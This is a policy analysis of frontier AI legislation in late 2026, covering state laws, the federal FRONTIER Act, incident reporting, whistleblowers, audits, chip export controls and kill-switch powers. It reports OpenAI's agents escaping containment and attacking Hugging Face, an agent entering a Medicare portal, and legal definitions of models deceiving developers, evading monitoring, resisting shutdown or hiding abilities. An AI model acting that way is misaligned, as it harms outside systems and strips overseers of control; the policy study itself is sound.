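Officials who want to know whether a model deceives its developers, or could help someone design a virus, mostly have to rely on what the developer tells them. Five measures would give them better information: published safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection, independent audits and a well-funded government testing body. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, thinks this part of the debate could move quickly, noting that large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and outside audits.

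But small differences in wording can decide whether a duty covers the incidents that worry each side.

### The laws that already exist

California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier developers, and the European Union's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first of the state laws.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start date |
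|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on new models; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, also above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |
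| European Union, AI Act | Companies that supply general-purpose models; the strictest duties start at about 10^25 operations | Document models; for the strongest ones, assess and reduce risks, secure the model and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

Illinois's SB 315 has similar disclosure and reporting duties and adds independent audits, which IAPP calls its main distinguishing characteristic. The New York State Senate's text of New York's law includes a section on rulemaking authority, so officials may be able to update some details without new legislation.

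The European fines could be far larger than the American ones. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a 3% fine is $1.5 billion. It would need to commit 1,500 violations in California, at $1 million each, to owe as much.

### Three versions of a federal law

The main federal proposal has changed twice since Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June 2026. The draft's safety duties covered frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It would have required them to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, with CAISI in charge, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Developers would have had 15 days to report a critical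 safety incident, or 24 hours if it put lives at imminent risk, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

On 23 July the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which kept most of the safety duties and left jobs, education and research to other bills. It would put a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge instead of CAISI. The under secretary would write detailed rules, receive incident reports and license auditors. The bill would also cut the usual reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. A Los Angeles Times columnist, in *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), describes it as the strongest federal regulation of AI yet proposed, but adds that it might not fully satisfy either safety advocates or big technology companies.

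Trahan's office released a summary of another version on 19 November. According to Lau and colleagues, that version would require developers to report more kinds of incident. It would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast reported that Trahan had not released the full text.

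Much of the anger at the June draft was about its limits on state laws, not its safety duties. The trade union federation AFL-CIO and the consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge were among those who objected to the limits (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Public Knowledge endorsed the July bill after the sponsors narrowed the limits, according to Capitol Releases. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the June draft "net-negative as written" but the July bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", as quoted in an essay supporting the bill by Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

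The July bill had 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring. But in September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no action since the House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced. Obernolte told Saxena he hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December, the last full month before the bill lapses.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

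Most duties in the July bill depend on its definition of catastrophic risk. Under the text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), this is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of these things:

- give help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
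- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

California's law uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, as the copy in Counsel Stack, a legal database, shows.

People with different concerns about AI can support this definition. Human extinction is far above the threshold, so the bill covers it without requiring legislators to agree on whether it is likely, and a senator who worries only about attacks on power grids can support the same words. But the phrase "single incident" excludes harm that builds up. If a model helped criminals steal $1 million from each of 2,000 companies in separate frauds, the $2 billion loss would not count. A slow loss of human influence over the economy, which some researchers fear more than a sudden takeover,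 would not count either.

The bill gives larger developers more duties:

| Developer | Test | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model by the day of release; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier | Also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; commission a yearly compliance audit; register; regularly report on risks from internal use |
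| Very large frontier | Also had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years | Have a licensed organisation judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

King supports the bill but sees a loophole in the last row. A research company could spend well over $10 billion before selling anything and still avoid the strictest checks because it had no revenue. He would apply those checks to a developer that meets either criterion. He also objects that the under secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it as training methods improve.

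### Safety frameworks that companies have to follow

A safety framework is a company's written account of how it decides whether a model is dangerous and what it will do if it is. Several large developers published frameworks before any law required them. The bill's most important requirement is therefore that a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. A company that promised to test every model for its ability to help build weapons and then skipped the test could owe up to $1 million for each day the violation continued.

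This gives companies a reason to promise less. A lawyer who sees that a precise promise can lead to a fine will suggest a vague one, such as "appropriate testing". The bill tries to prevent this by having the under secretary set minimum requirements within 180 days and review them at least once a year.

But it lets the company choose its own danger thresholds. A company can also loosen its framework and wait up to 30 days before publishing its reasons. It could raise a threshold on Monday, release a model on Tuesday that would have failed the old threshold, and explain the change four weeks later, as long as the new framework still met the minimum requirements. A short waiting period before a looser framework took effect would give officials and the public time to object.

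People who support published frameworks disagree about who should set the limits. King praises the bill for keeping technical standards out of the statute, since today's tests will soon be obsolete. Others want officials to set the limits because they fear that a company would choose ones it can easily meet. Doug Fiefia's bill in Utah left the choice to companies, and the White House still opposed it.

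### When does a company have to report an incident?

Incident reports are meant to warn officials about problems that a company would rather keep quiet. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, wants developers to report loss of control over AI agents, dangerous hacking abilities, failures of important safeguards and unsafe self-improvement, according to Crowell & Moring. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, also wants compulsory reports, according to Lau and colleagues. Representative Deborah Ross, a Democrat, has a bill that would make it easier to report flaws voluntarily.

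The harder question is how serious an event must be before a company has to report it. The FRONTIER Act lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out
- a catastrophic risk actually causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

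*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the four require no harm. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. That wording spares companies from reporting every minor failure, but it means the state may not hear about a dangerous failure until someone is hurt.

The federal bill's weakness is that it doesn't define "loss of control". Suppose an AI agent ignores an instruction to stop and runs for another 20 seconds before an engineer shuts it down. One company's lawyers might report this as a loss of control, while another's might decide the engineer was in control throughout. The under secretary could issue guidance, but an agreed definition before the first disputed case would be better.

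The 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If the incident puts anyone at imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell law enforcement within 24 hours of discovering it.

### What the duties would have changed in 2026

California's SB 53 was already in force when the Hugging Face attack happened. Its rule on loss of control probably did not require OpenAI to report the attack, because it was a computer break-in with no reported injuries. The rule on deception might have applied if the agents had misled OpenAI to get around its controls.

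Under the FRONTIER Act, losing control of the agents would have been enough to require OpenAI to report the attack. The bill covers internal use, so an internal exercise would not have been exempt. But the reporting deadline would not have helped OpenAI notice the attack sooner, and the company took many days to discover that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face could also have reported the break-in, because the bill lets any member of the public do so. But it might not have known whose agents they were, and officials would not have had to review its report.

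Suppose a company takes ten days to notice an attack by its agents. If it uses the whole 15 days allowed in the June draft, officials hear after 25 days. With the 72-hour limit in the July bill, they hear after 13. If better monitoring also let the company notice within two days, officials would hear after five. Once the deadline is short, most of the remaining delay comes from poor monitoring, which a reporting duty doesn't directly fix.

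Even a report on the fifth day would come too late to stop a three-day attack, so its main value would be in preventing the next one. If four other developers used similar containment, a quick warning might lead them to repair it. But the bill doesn't require officials to warn other developers. The under secretary would send Congress a yearly summary of incidents, without company names, starting in 2028. That is much too slow for the aviation-style learning from close calls that Luke Muehlhauser wanted.

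The checks on internal use are the duties most likely to have prevented the attack. A very large developer would need a licensed outside organisation to judge its safeguards for the models it uses internally and those it releases. Inspectors who examined the containment before the exercise might have found the weakness if they had thought to look for it, though OpenAI's own staff had missed it.

In another 2026 case, Australia learned only after a delay that an AI agent had access to a portal of Medicare, its public health insurance scheme. A shorter reporting deadline in American law would not have solved that problem. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would report to the Commerce Department, and state attorneys general could ask for copies, but the reporting section doesn't require anyone to tell the owner of the affected system or a foreign government. It would also direct the under secretary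 to restrict the reports to people with a specific need to see them.

The Medicare incident might not have qualified in any case. Reading records through a portal would not normally cause 50 injuries or $1 billion in damage, so whether it qualified would depend on whether the developer had lost control of its agent or been deceived by it. A more useful rule for Australia would require a developer to notify the system's owner whenever its agent enters a system without permission. That rule would not require an estimate of catastrophic risk, and the owner could start protecting people's data immediately.

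### Protecting employees who speak up

Rules about monitoring and reporting depend on a company's leaders wanting to know about problems and being willing to admit them. Whistleblower protection is for cases where an employee knows something that the leaders are hiding or ignoring. It also costs the government little, since it doesn't need to test anything until someone comes forward.

SB 53 protects an employee who reasonably believes that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. Large developers must also give employees a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company. But the law's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the servers might be the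 first to see an agent escape, but would have to rely on older, more general laws for protection.

People disagree about how far the protection should go. Fiefia's Utah bill would have let whistleblowers sue. California protects reports to the state attorney general, to federal authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not to journalists. Companies can reasonably defend that limit, because technical details given to a newspaper may also reach a rival or a foreign government. The argument is weaker when officials already know about a danger and do nothing.

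Legal protection may not be enough to persuade someone to speak up. Suppose an employee would lose $5 million in unvested shares if the company fired them. They might recover the money by suing, but only after several years of uncertainty. A law that let the shares continue to vest during the case would remove part of the pressure to stay silent.

People as far apart as Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo support whistleblower protection, but the main federal bill no longer includes it. The June draft did, but Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists none in the July bill's nine sections. According to Crowell & Moring, whistleblower protection is on the agenda of Scott Wiener, who wrote several California AI laws and joins the House in January 2027.

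### Two jobs for an auditor

Independent audits are meant to catch what companies miss and employees don't report. Under the FRONTIER Act, every large developer would hire an outside auditor once a year to check whether it was following its own framework. A very large developer would also hire a federally licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether the framework was good enough. King compares the first job to a professor quickly checking that a student's essay is complete and on topic, and the second to the much harder work of judging its arguments.

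The verifier would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months, it would send a report to both the company and the under secretary at the same time, so the company couldn't hold back a bad one. The company would then have 14 days to describe what it had done, or intended to do, about the recommended corrections. The verifier would have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that was adequate. Within 30 days of getting the original report, the company would send the opinion to the under secretary and publish a redacted version of the report.

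Keith reports that Matt Schruers of CCIA, the technology trade group, wants lawmakers to first define what an audit would measure, perhaps with help from the International Organization for Standardization. The bill's standard is that safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of each.

A verifier would struggle to apply this standard. Suppose a model is expected to bring $200 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the safeguards are acceptable. If the chance is 3%, the expected damage is $300 billion and they are not. No current test can reliably distinguish a 1% risk from a 3% risk, so two honest verifiers could examine the same model and reach opposite conclusions. Many people would also be shocked that a law could accept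 a 1% chance of a $10 trillion disaster.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports the bill but wants its sponsors to clarify some of the auditing provisions, according to Capitol Releases. The provisions would be better if they had verifiers check particular safeguards, for example whether a shutdown system works or agents can get out of a test environment. Those checks would assess risk less completely, but different verifiers would be more likely to agree on the results.

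### If the company ignores the report

Critics say disclosure laws produce paperwork without action, and the FRONTIER Act is partly open to this complaint. The Act sets fines of up to $1 million a day for a company that refuses access, misses a deadline or makes a material misrepresentation to the under secretary. It lists no fine for a company that honestly replies that it won't make a correction, so the company could carry on as before even if the verifier called its response inadequate.

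The company would still face some pressure to make corrections. The under secretary could write rules about when corrections are compulsory. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could order the work to stop. A published summary could also embarrass the company or worry its customers. If a disaster followed, victims could argue in court that the company had known about the danger and chosen not to act.

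Whether this is enough depends on how often serious problems are also imminent. If a verifier finds that an agent could probably copy its own weights to an outside server, but nobody has seen it try, the danger may be real but not imminent. Fining companies that don't fix such a flaw within a set period would do more than requiring another report. It would also be harder to pass into law, because the verifier's judgement would decide what a company had to change.

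### Auditors chosen and paid by the company

Under the FRONTIER Act, each developer would choose and pay its own verifier. Fiefia told Keith's panel that Utah lawmakers were considering how to prevent conflicts of interest under the same arrangement. They also had to work out how to make audits compulsory without expanding government.

King argues that competition among verifiers is an advantage because they would build up a record, and no developer would want one known for being slow or incompetent. But the bill shares a weakness with the White House Accord, since a company that wants to release a model next month may prefer a verifier known for asking few questions.

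The bill has several defences against this. A company and its yearly auditor could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the result. A verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry to get a licence, and could lose the licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. Congress's audit office would report every year on whether verifiers were still independent. *Congress moves at tech pace* takes this requirement as a sign that lawmakers remember what went wrong in finance.

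Another provision weakens those defences by barring lawsuits against a licensed verifier over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless the verifier's wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Without this protection, a small firm might refuse the work, because it could never pay for a $10 billion disaster. But with it, a careless verifier mainly risks losing its licence, and officials might hesitate to revoke that if only two or three firms could do the job.

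Congress could remove most of the conflict of interest by having the under secretary assign verifiers and pay them with fees from developers. Developers could then no longer shop for a lenient verifier. But the government would take on more work, and a badly run office could assign verifiers who didn't understand the models.

### Too few people who can do the work

Verifiers need people who know how to test frontier models, and many of those people work for the companies that build the models. King expects former AI engineers, insurance specialists and staff of government safety institutes to join new auditing firms. That may happen once the law guarantees the firms customers, but some recruits would have to give up shares in their former employers to be considered independent.

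The bill deals with the shortage of verifiers by giving very large developers a year to hire one, starting when the under secretary first licenses a verifier with room for a client. If Congress passed the bill on 1 March 2027, the under secretary would have until 28 August 2027 to write the licensing rules. If the first licence took another six months, developers would have until about the end of February 2029 to hire a verifier, and the first report might not arrive until August 2029, about two and a half years after the law passed.

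If no organisation ever qualified, the duty would never begin. The yearly compliance audits are a partial safeguard, since they don't require a licensed verifier and would start one year after the law passed. But these auditors would only check whether the company was keeping its own promises.

California's legislature has also considered bills affecting the supply of AI auditors. The 2025 text of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and allowed people to report an auditor's misconduct. The 2025 text of SB 813 would have had the state approve private organisations to certify AI systems. Public lists and complaints could help officials find bad auditors, but they wouldn't train new auditors.

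### A government body that can check the checkers

Officials who can't test a model themselves have to trust either the company or its auditor. CAISI already tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but those companies take part voluntarily. With more funding, CAISI could develop standard tests, repeat an auditor's work and notice when two auditors judge similar models differently.

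The June draft would have given CAISI $300 million over three years. That is 3% of the July bill's threshold for a very large company, which is $10 billion in spending over the same period. It is still a lot for an office that only has to test models, not build them. King wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI but doesn't want CAISI to become a regulator, and he would leave licensing and enforcement to other officials.

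The July bill removes CAISI from the audit system, and the official summary mentions no money for CAISI. The under secretary could order an extra assessment to repeat or check an earlier one, but a licensed verifier would carry it out. This leaves the government without its own technical staff to settle a dispute between a company and its verifier. Congress could fund CAISI in a separate bill, which might be easier to pass because it would impose no duties on companies.

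Agreement on a testing body will probably last while participation is voluntary, but disputes start when officials can make demands. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a proposal described by Rep. Whitesides's office, would have CAISI track how far AI systems can develop later models by themselves. Government evaluators could ask companies how much of this work happens without human review. The answers would be valuable because they concern one of the most feared ways of losing control of AI, but companies would regard them as trade secrets and ask what happens if they refuse to provide them.

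### Little evidence from the laws in force

As of early December 2026, there is little public evidence about whether the laws reduce risk. SB 53 has applied for less than a year. Incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services are confidential, as are the summaries of risks from internal use that large developers send through a channel described in Counsel Stack. The state's first yearly summary of incidents, due in 2027, will combine the reports and leave out company names. The European Commission has been able to fine suppliers of general-purpose models only since August 2026.

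Researchers could study what SB 53 changed by comparing the promises in each company's framework before and after the law took effect. Counting published frameworks would not be enough, because several companies had them before the law required them. If companies replaced specific limits with general statements once they could be fined, the law would have made the frameworks less useful.

The Hugging Face attack can serve as another check because it is already public. California officials could say whether they received a report of it and whether they thought SB 53 required one. If they received no report and thought none was required, legislators could make companies report a loss of control even if it injures no one.

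## Chip controls and powers to stop AI systems

Chip controls would limit who can get the computing power to train a frontier model. Stop powers would let an official order a company to restrict a model or switch it off, which incident reports alone don't allow. In early December 2026, chip controls were much closer to becoming federal law than any of the frontier safety bills, but people who fear an AI catastrophe disagree about whether chip controls make one less likely.

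### How export controls could help or hurt

Developers train frontier models on thousands of specialised chips, and the leading designer of these chips is Nvidia, an American company. Export controls make it illegal to sell certain chips to certain countries without a licence. The US bars Nvidia from selling its Blackwell chips to China, but since December 2025 the Trump administration has licensed some sales of the older H200. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China.

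Chip controls leave Chinese developers with fewer chips, so they have to train smaller models or take longer. Marsh thinks this would help most if dangerous AI arrives soon and the US government is trying to build a lead over China. But he sees two drawbacks. Chinese companies that can't buy chips legally have a reason to smuggle them, and inspectors would struggle to find smuggled chips if the two countries later agreed to limit AI. The controls also encourage China to build its own chip industry, which makes later controls less effective.

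A former congressman makes the second argument from experience in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites with no American parts, and the American industry suffered. He sees the same thing happening with chips, citing Huawei's AI chip shipments in China, which rose from more than 300,000 in the first half of 2025 to 572,000 in the first half of 2026.

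Those figures show that Huawei is growing, but its sales might have risen anyway as demand for AI grew. The important comparison is between China's total computing power and what it would have had if American companies could sell there freely.

The effect of chip export controls may change over time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without controls China would buy a million American chips a year and make 300,000 of its own, while with controls it would smuggle in 100,000 and make 600,000. If all the chips were equally good, the controls would cut its yearly supply from 1.3 million to 700,000. But if Chinese production then grew by 30% a year with controls and stayed flat without them, after three years China would be getting more chips with controls than without. If the American chips were better, the controls would work for longer.

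This is one reason people at the AI Futures Project can share the same fears and still disagree. Marsh writes that "opinions within AI Futures vary" on export controls, without saying who takes which side. What Chinese chipmakers achieve in the next five years matters much less to someone who expects superintelligence in two years than to someone who expects it in ten. People there can also disagree about whether America would use a bigger lead to work on safety or decide that it no longer needs a deal with China.

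Marsh prefers allowing sales to China of chips with a built-in way for outsiders to check on them. China would have less reason to smuggle them, and its data centres would already contain hardware that inspectors could use if the two countries reached a deal. But China might find a way to disable the mechanism and keep the chips.

He is also somewhat more hopeful about controls on the machines that make chips, because they slow China's efforts to replace American chips. In the long run, though, these controls might help Chinese machine makers, just as chip controls help Huawei.

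### How three chip bills joined the defence bill

Congress has been considering three bills on these subjects:

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Block sales of chips as advanced as Blackwell to China and other "countries of concern"; stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely in foreign data centres |
| Chip Security Act | Have the Commerce Department require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad |
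| MATCH Act | Have officials negotiate with allies over sales of chipmaking equipment to China, then apply American controls to foreign companies |

A year earlier, bills like these were failing. In 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over Chinese customers in buying AI chips, but negotiators dropped it from the defence bill after Nvidia and the White House opposed it. Republicans were still divided in January 2026, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had proposed an early version of the OVERWATCH Act, which would have let Congress block chip sales much as it can block arms sales. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, endorsed a post criticising the bill for limiting Trump's authority.

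A scandal at Nvidia changed the politics of chip controls. In late October, the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer already suspected of helping China get restricted chips. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, admitted to an affair with the executive and resigned on 12 November, but returned 11 days later after Trump lobbied the board. Huang says he doesn't believe she was a spy, and Beijing rejects the allegation. Nobody has publicly proved the allegation, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*.

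By then the Senate's version of the defence bill already contained all three measures, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The White House had added the section on foreign data centres to the OVERWATCH Act but had not endorsed any of the bills. The bills' sponsors used the scandal to push for keeping the measures in the final version.

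On 3 December, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, told anyone looking for bipartisanship that "you have found one" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

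Scott approved adding the three bills to the final defence package the same day. Unnamed sources quoted by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* say his was the last approval the bills needed. As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the package and Congress had not passed it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Lau and colleagues say the package would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China, while Eastland says the ban would last at least 18 months.

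The scandal gave Congress good evidence that chips get past the current controls, but no evidence about whether tighter controls would reduce existential risk. The senators weren't asking that question, and Scott's opening speech was about winning a race with China.

### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act's location checks could help with both export controls and a future deal. Nvidia relies heavily on what its customers tell it. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Huang said smuggled chips come "from our customers' customers' customer", and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed after some of Nvidia's inspections were blocked. A location check that worked remotely would not require on-site access.

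One way to check a chip's location is to measure how quickly it answers a message. A trusted computer sends a question that only that chip can answer, because the chip holds a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip that replies that quickly to a computer in Singapore can't be in China. A smuggler can make the reply slower but not faster, so the chip can't appear closer than it is. But a slow reply proves little, because the network may be busy, and the test fails if someone copies the secret key.

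The chip industry has called such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Three days before Huang's hearing, Nvidia announced that many of its foreign customers would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits. The rule covers "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI computing power. The announcement weakens the claim that tracking may be infeasible, but Nvidia had a strong reason to announce a solution that week, and the software has not yet been shown to work against smugglers who control the machines and want to fool it.

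Even a perfect location check would not detect a Chinese company renting a legal chip in Malaysia over the internet. Scott raised reports of such rentals in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule on them in November, and the OVERWATCH Act would add to it. Enforcing either requires knowing who the customer is and what the chips are used for, which can't be determined from a chip's location.

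### Counting chips and limiting what they run

Marsh proposes a chip registry, a database of where each powerful AI chip is and who owns it. He thinks the government could begin without a new law by using the Defense Production Act to demand information from American companies. Intelligence agencies could look for foreign data centres, which are large and give off a lot of heat. If China later built its own registry, the two countries could compare them.

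The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips under a deal. If the world has ten million chips, 150,000 would stay hidden. If each performs 10^15 operations a second, someone who gathered them all in one place would need about eight days to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in several current laws and bills. The project thinks a cheater would need far more computing power than that to build anything decisive, and the registry's usefulness depends on whether the project is right.

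A registry also can't show how the recorded chips are being used. If two countries agreed to stop training new models, the simplest way to be sure both had stopped would be to unplug the data centres. But that would also shut down the AI products people use every day, and Marsh expects powerful AI companies to lobby hard against it.

Marsh therefore wants a way to convert data centres so that they can only run models from an approved list. He calls this an inference-only retrofit (inference means running a finished model). Nobody has yet built a full working version. He suggests that the government pay for prototypes, try them in small American data centres, and then require new data centres to be ready for quick conversion.

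| Tool | What a government could check | What it would miss | Readiness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Whether a known chip is where its owner says | Who is using it, and for what | Some tracking software exists, but hasn't faced determined smugglers | Probably low for software; higher if it needs new hardware |
| Chip registry | How many chips exist and who owns them | Hidden chips, and what the recorded ones are doing | Could start now with American chips | Mostly staff and intelligence work |
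| Inference-only retrofit | Whether a declared data centre is training new models | Undeclared data centres | Needs research and trials | Research, equipment and a few thousand installers and auditors |

Marsh doesn't estimate the cost of the registry or the retrofits. If his "few thousand" staff meant 3,000 people at $200,000 a year each, their pay would total $600 million a year, not counting equipment. That is a lot to spend before a deal exists, but designing and testing the system first would cost much less.

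Retrofits also have a weakness that better engineering might not fix. An approved model could still help people invent better training methods, perhaps for use in a hidden data centre, so a ban on training gives less protection as the approved models become more capable. Whoever decided which models to approve would also have great power over the industry.

### Who could order a model to stop

Two bills would let a member of the cabinet stop or restrict a frontier model. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act. The FRONTIER Act combines emergency orders with its audit and reporting duties. The table follows the texts in U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) and U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), and the summary from Rep. Trahan's office:

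| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of homeland security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | Secretary of commerce, after consulting the new under secretary for AI security |
| Required finding | A "covered incident" has occurred | A model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| What the order can do | Anything proportionate, from limiting access to a full shutdown | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use |
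| How long it lasts | No expiry date | 45 days at most for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable after a new finding |
| Appeal to the secretary | Within 48 hours, with an answer within five days | Within ten days, with a hearing and an answer within 30 days |
| Appeal to a court | Within 60 days, to a federal appeals court in Washington | Generally only after a final order, to a federal district court in Washington |
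| Penalty for defying the order | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million a day, and criminal penalties if wilful |

Under either bill, the order stays in force during the appeal unless the secretary or a court decides otherwise.

The Kill Switch Act would also require companies to keep the technical ability to cut off users and shut a model down. The government would not have its own switch or access to the companies' servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The secretary could start with a milder step, such as reducing a model's computing power.

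A covered incident can be unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage. It can also be a model interfering with a shutdown, hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring system, or pursuing an unintended goal. These last three don't require harm. Read literally, the last could cover a coding assistant that pursues a trivial goal its developer didn't intend. The requirement for a proportionate response should stop an official from closing a whole company's service over that, but a judge might not consider the question for weeks.

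The FRONTIER Act has almost the opposite problem. Its reporting duty covers even a loss of control that hurts nobody, but the secretary could act only on a risk that met the bill's definition of catastrophic. *Congress moves at tech pace* criticizes the bill for letting officials see much more than they could act on.

The bill's strictness depends on the word "imminent", which it defines as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. A court might decide that disaster has to be close. But "present or impending" describes the risk, not the disaster, so a secretary could argue that a model with dangerous abilities and poor safeguards poses a present risk even if nothing is about to go wrong. Congress should settle this before passing the bill, because the two readings create very different powers.

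### The attack neither bill would have stopped

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. But the attack began in an internal test with an unreleased model, and the bill excludes incidents during "structured testing". Broadband Breakfast asks whether the bill would cover such a case. The bill probably should. Companies need to provoke bad behaviour safely, so the exclusion makes sense for a test that stays inside a controlled environment, but it could end when a model gets out and affects someone else's computers.

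The bill's revenue test may leave another gap. It covers a company that earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means a particular model, a company could release a new model in January and face no duties for it until the next year. The secretary could fix this when updating the definitions, which the bill requires within 90 days of the law taking effect.

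The FRONTIER Act covers internal use, but the attack was over before OpenAI noticed it. An order might have helped afterwards by making OpenAI keep similar models offline until it had repaired its containment.

### The case for a stop power, and the risk of abuse

Supporters say that AI systems are starting to act on their own, and that it should be clear who has authority before one goes wrong. Reps. Lieu and Moran present their kill switch bill as a way to slow or shut down a system that could cause catastrophic harm (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and Americans for Responsible Innovation are among the groups that endorsed it, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. The Leadership Now Project also wants the government to be able to halt the release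 of catastrophically risky models, Lau and colleagues report.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Reason that officials are more likely to misuse the power to halt AI systems than to stop an emergency with it (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). He also fears that companies will do the minimum the law requires and stop competing on safety.

The commerce secretary, whose office would issue the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, could misuse that power to hurt a rival of a favoured company, or refuse to use it against a friend. Recent events make this worry somewhat more credible. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings linked to the family of Howard Lutnick, the current secretary, influenced his handling of chip exports, though they have not shown that the holdings did. The president he serves also recently pressed a company's board to reinstate its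 chief executive.

The bill has several protections against this. The secretary would have to explain a final order in writing, justify a provisional one with evidence if the company asked for a hearing, and send every order to Congress within three days. A second provisional order would need materially different facts. But the secretary or an official the secretary chose would run the hearing, and courts generally could not intervene before a final order. An unjustified order could therefore keep a company from working on its best model for up to 45 days, long enough for it to lose the lead.

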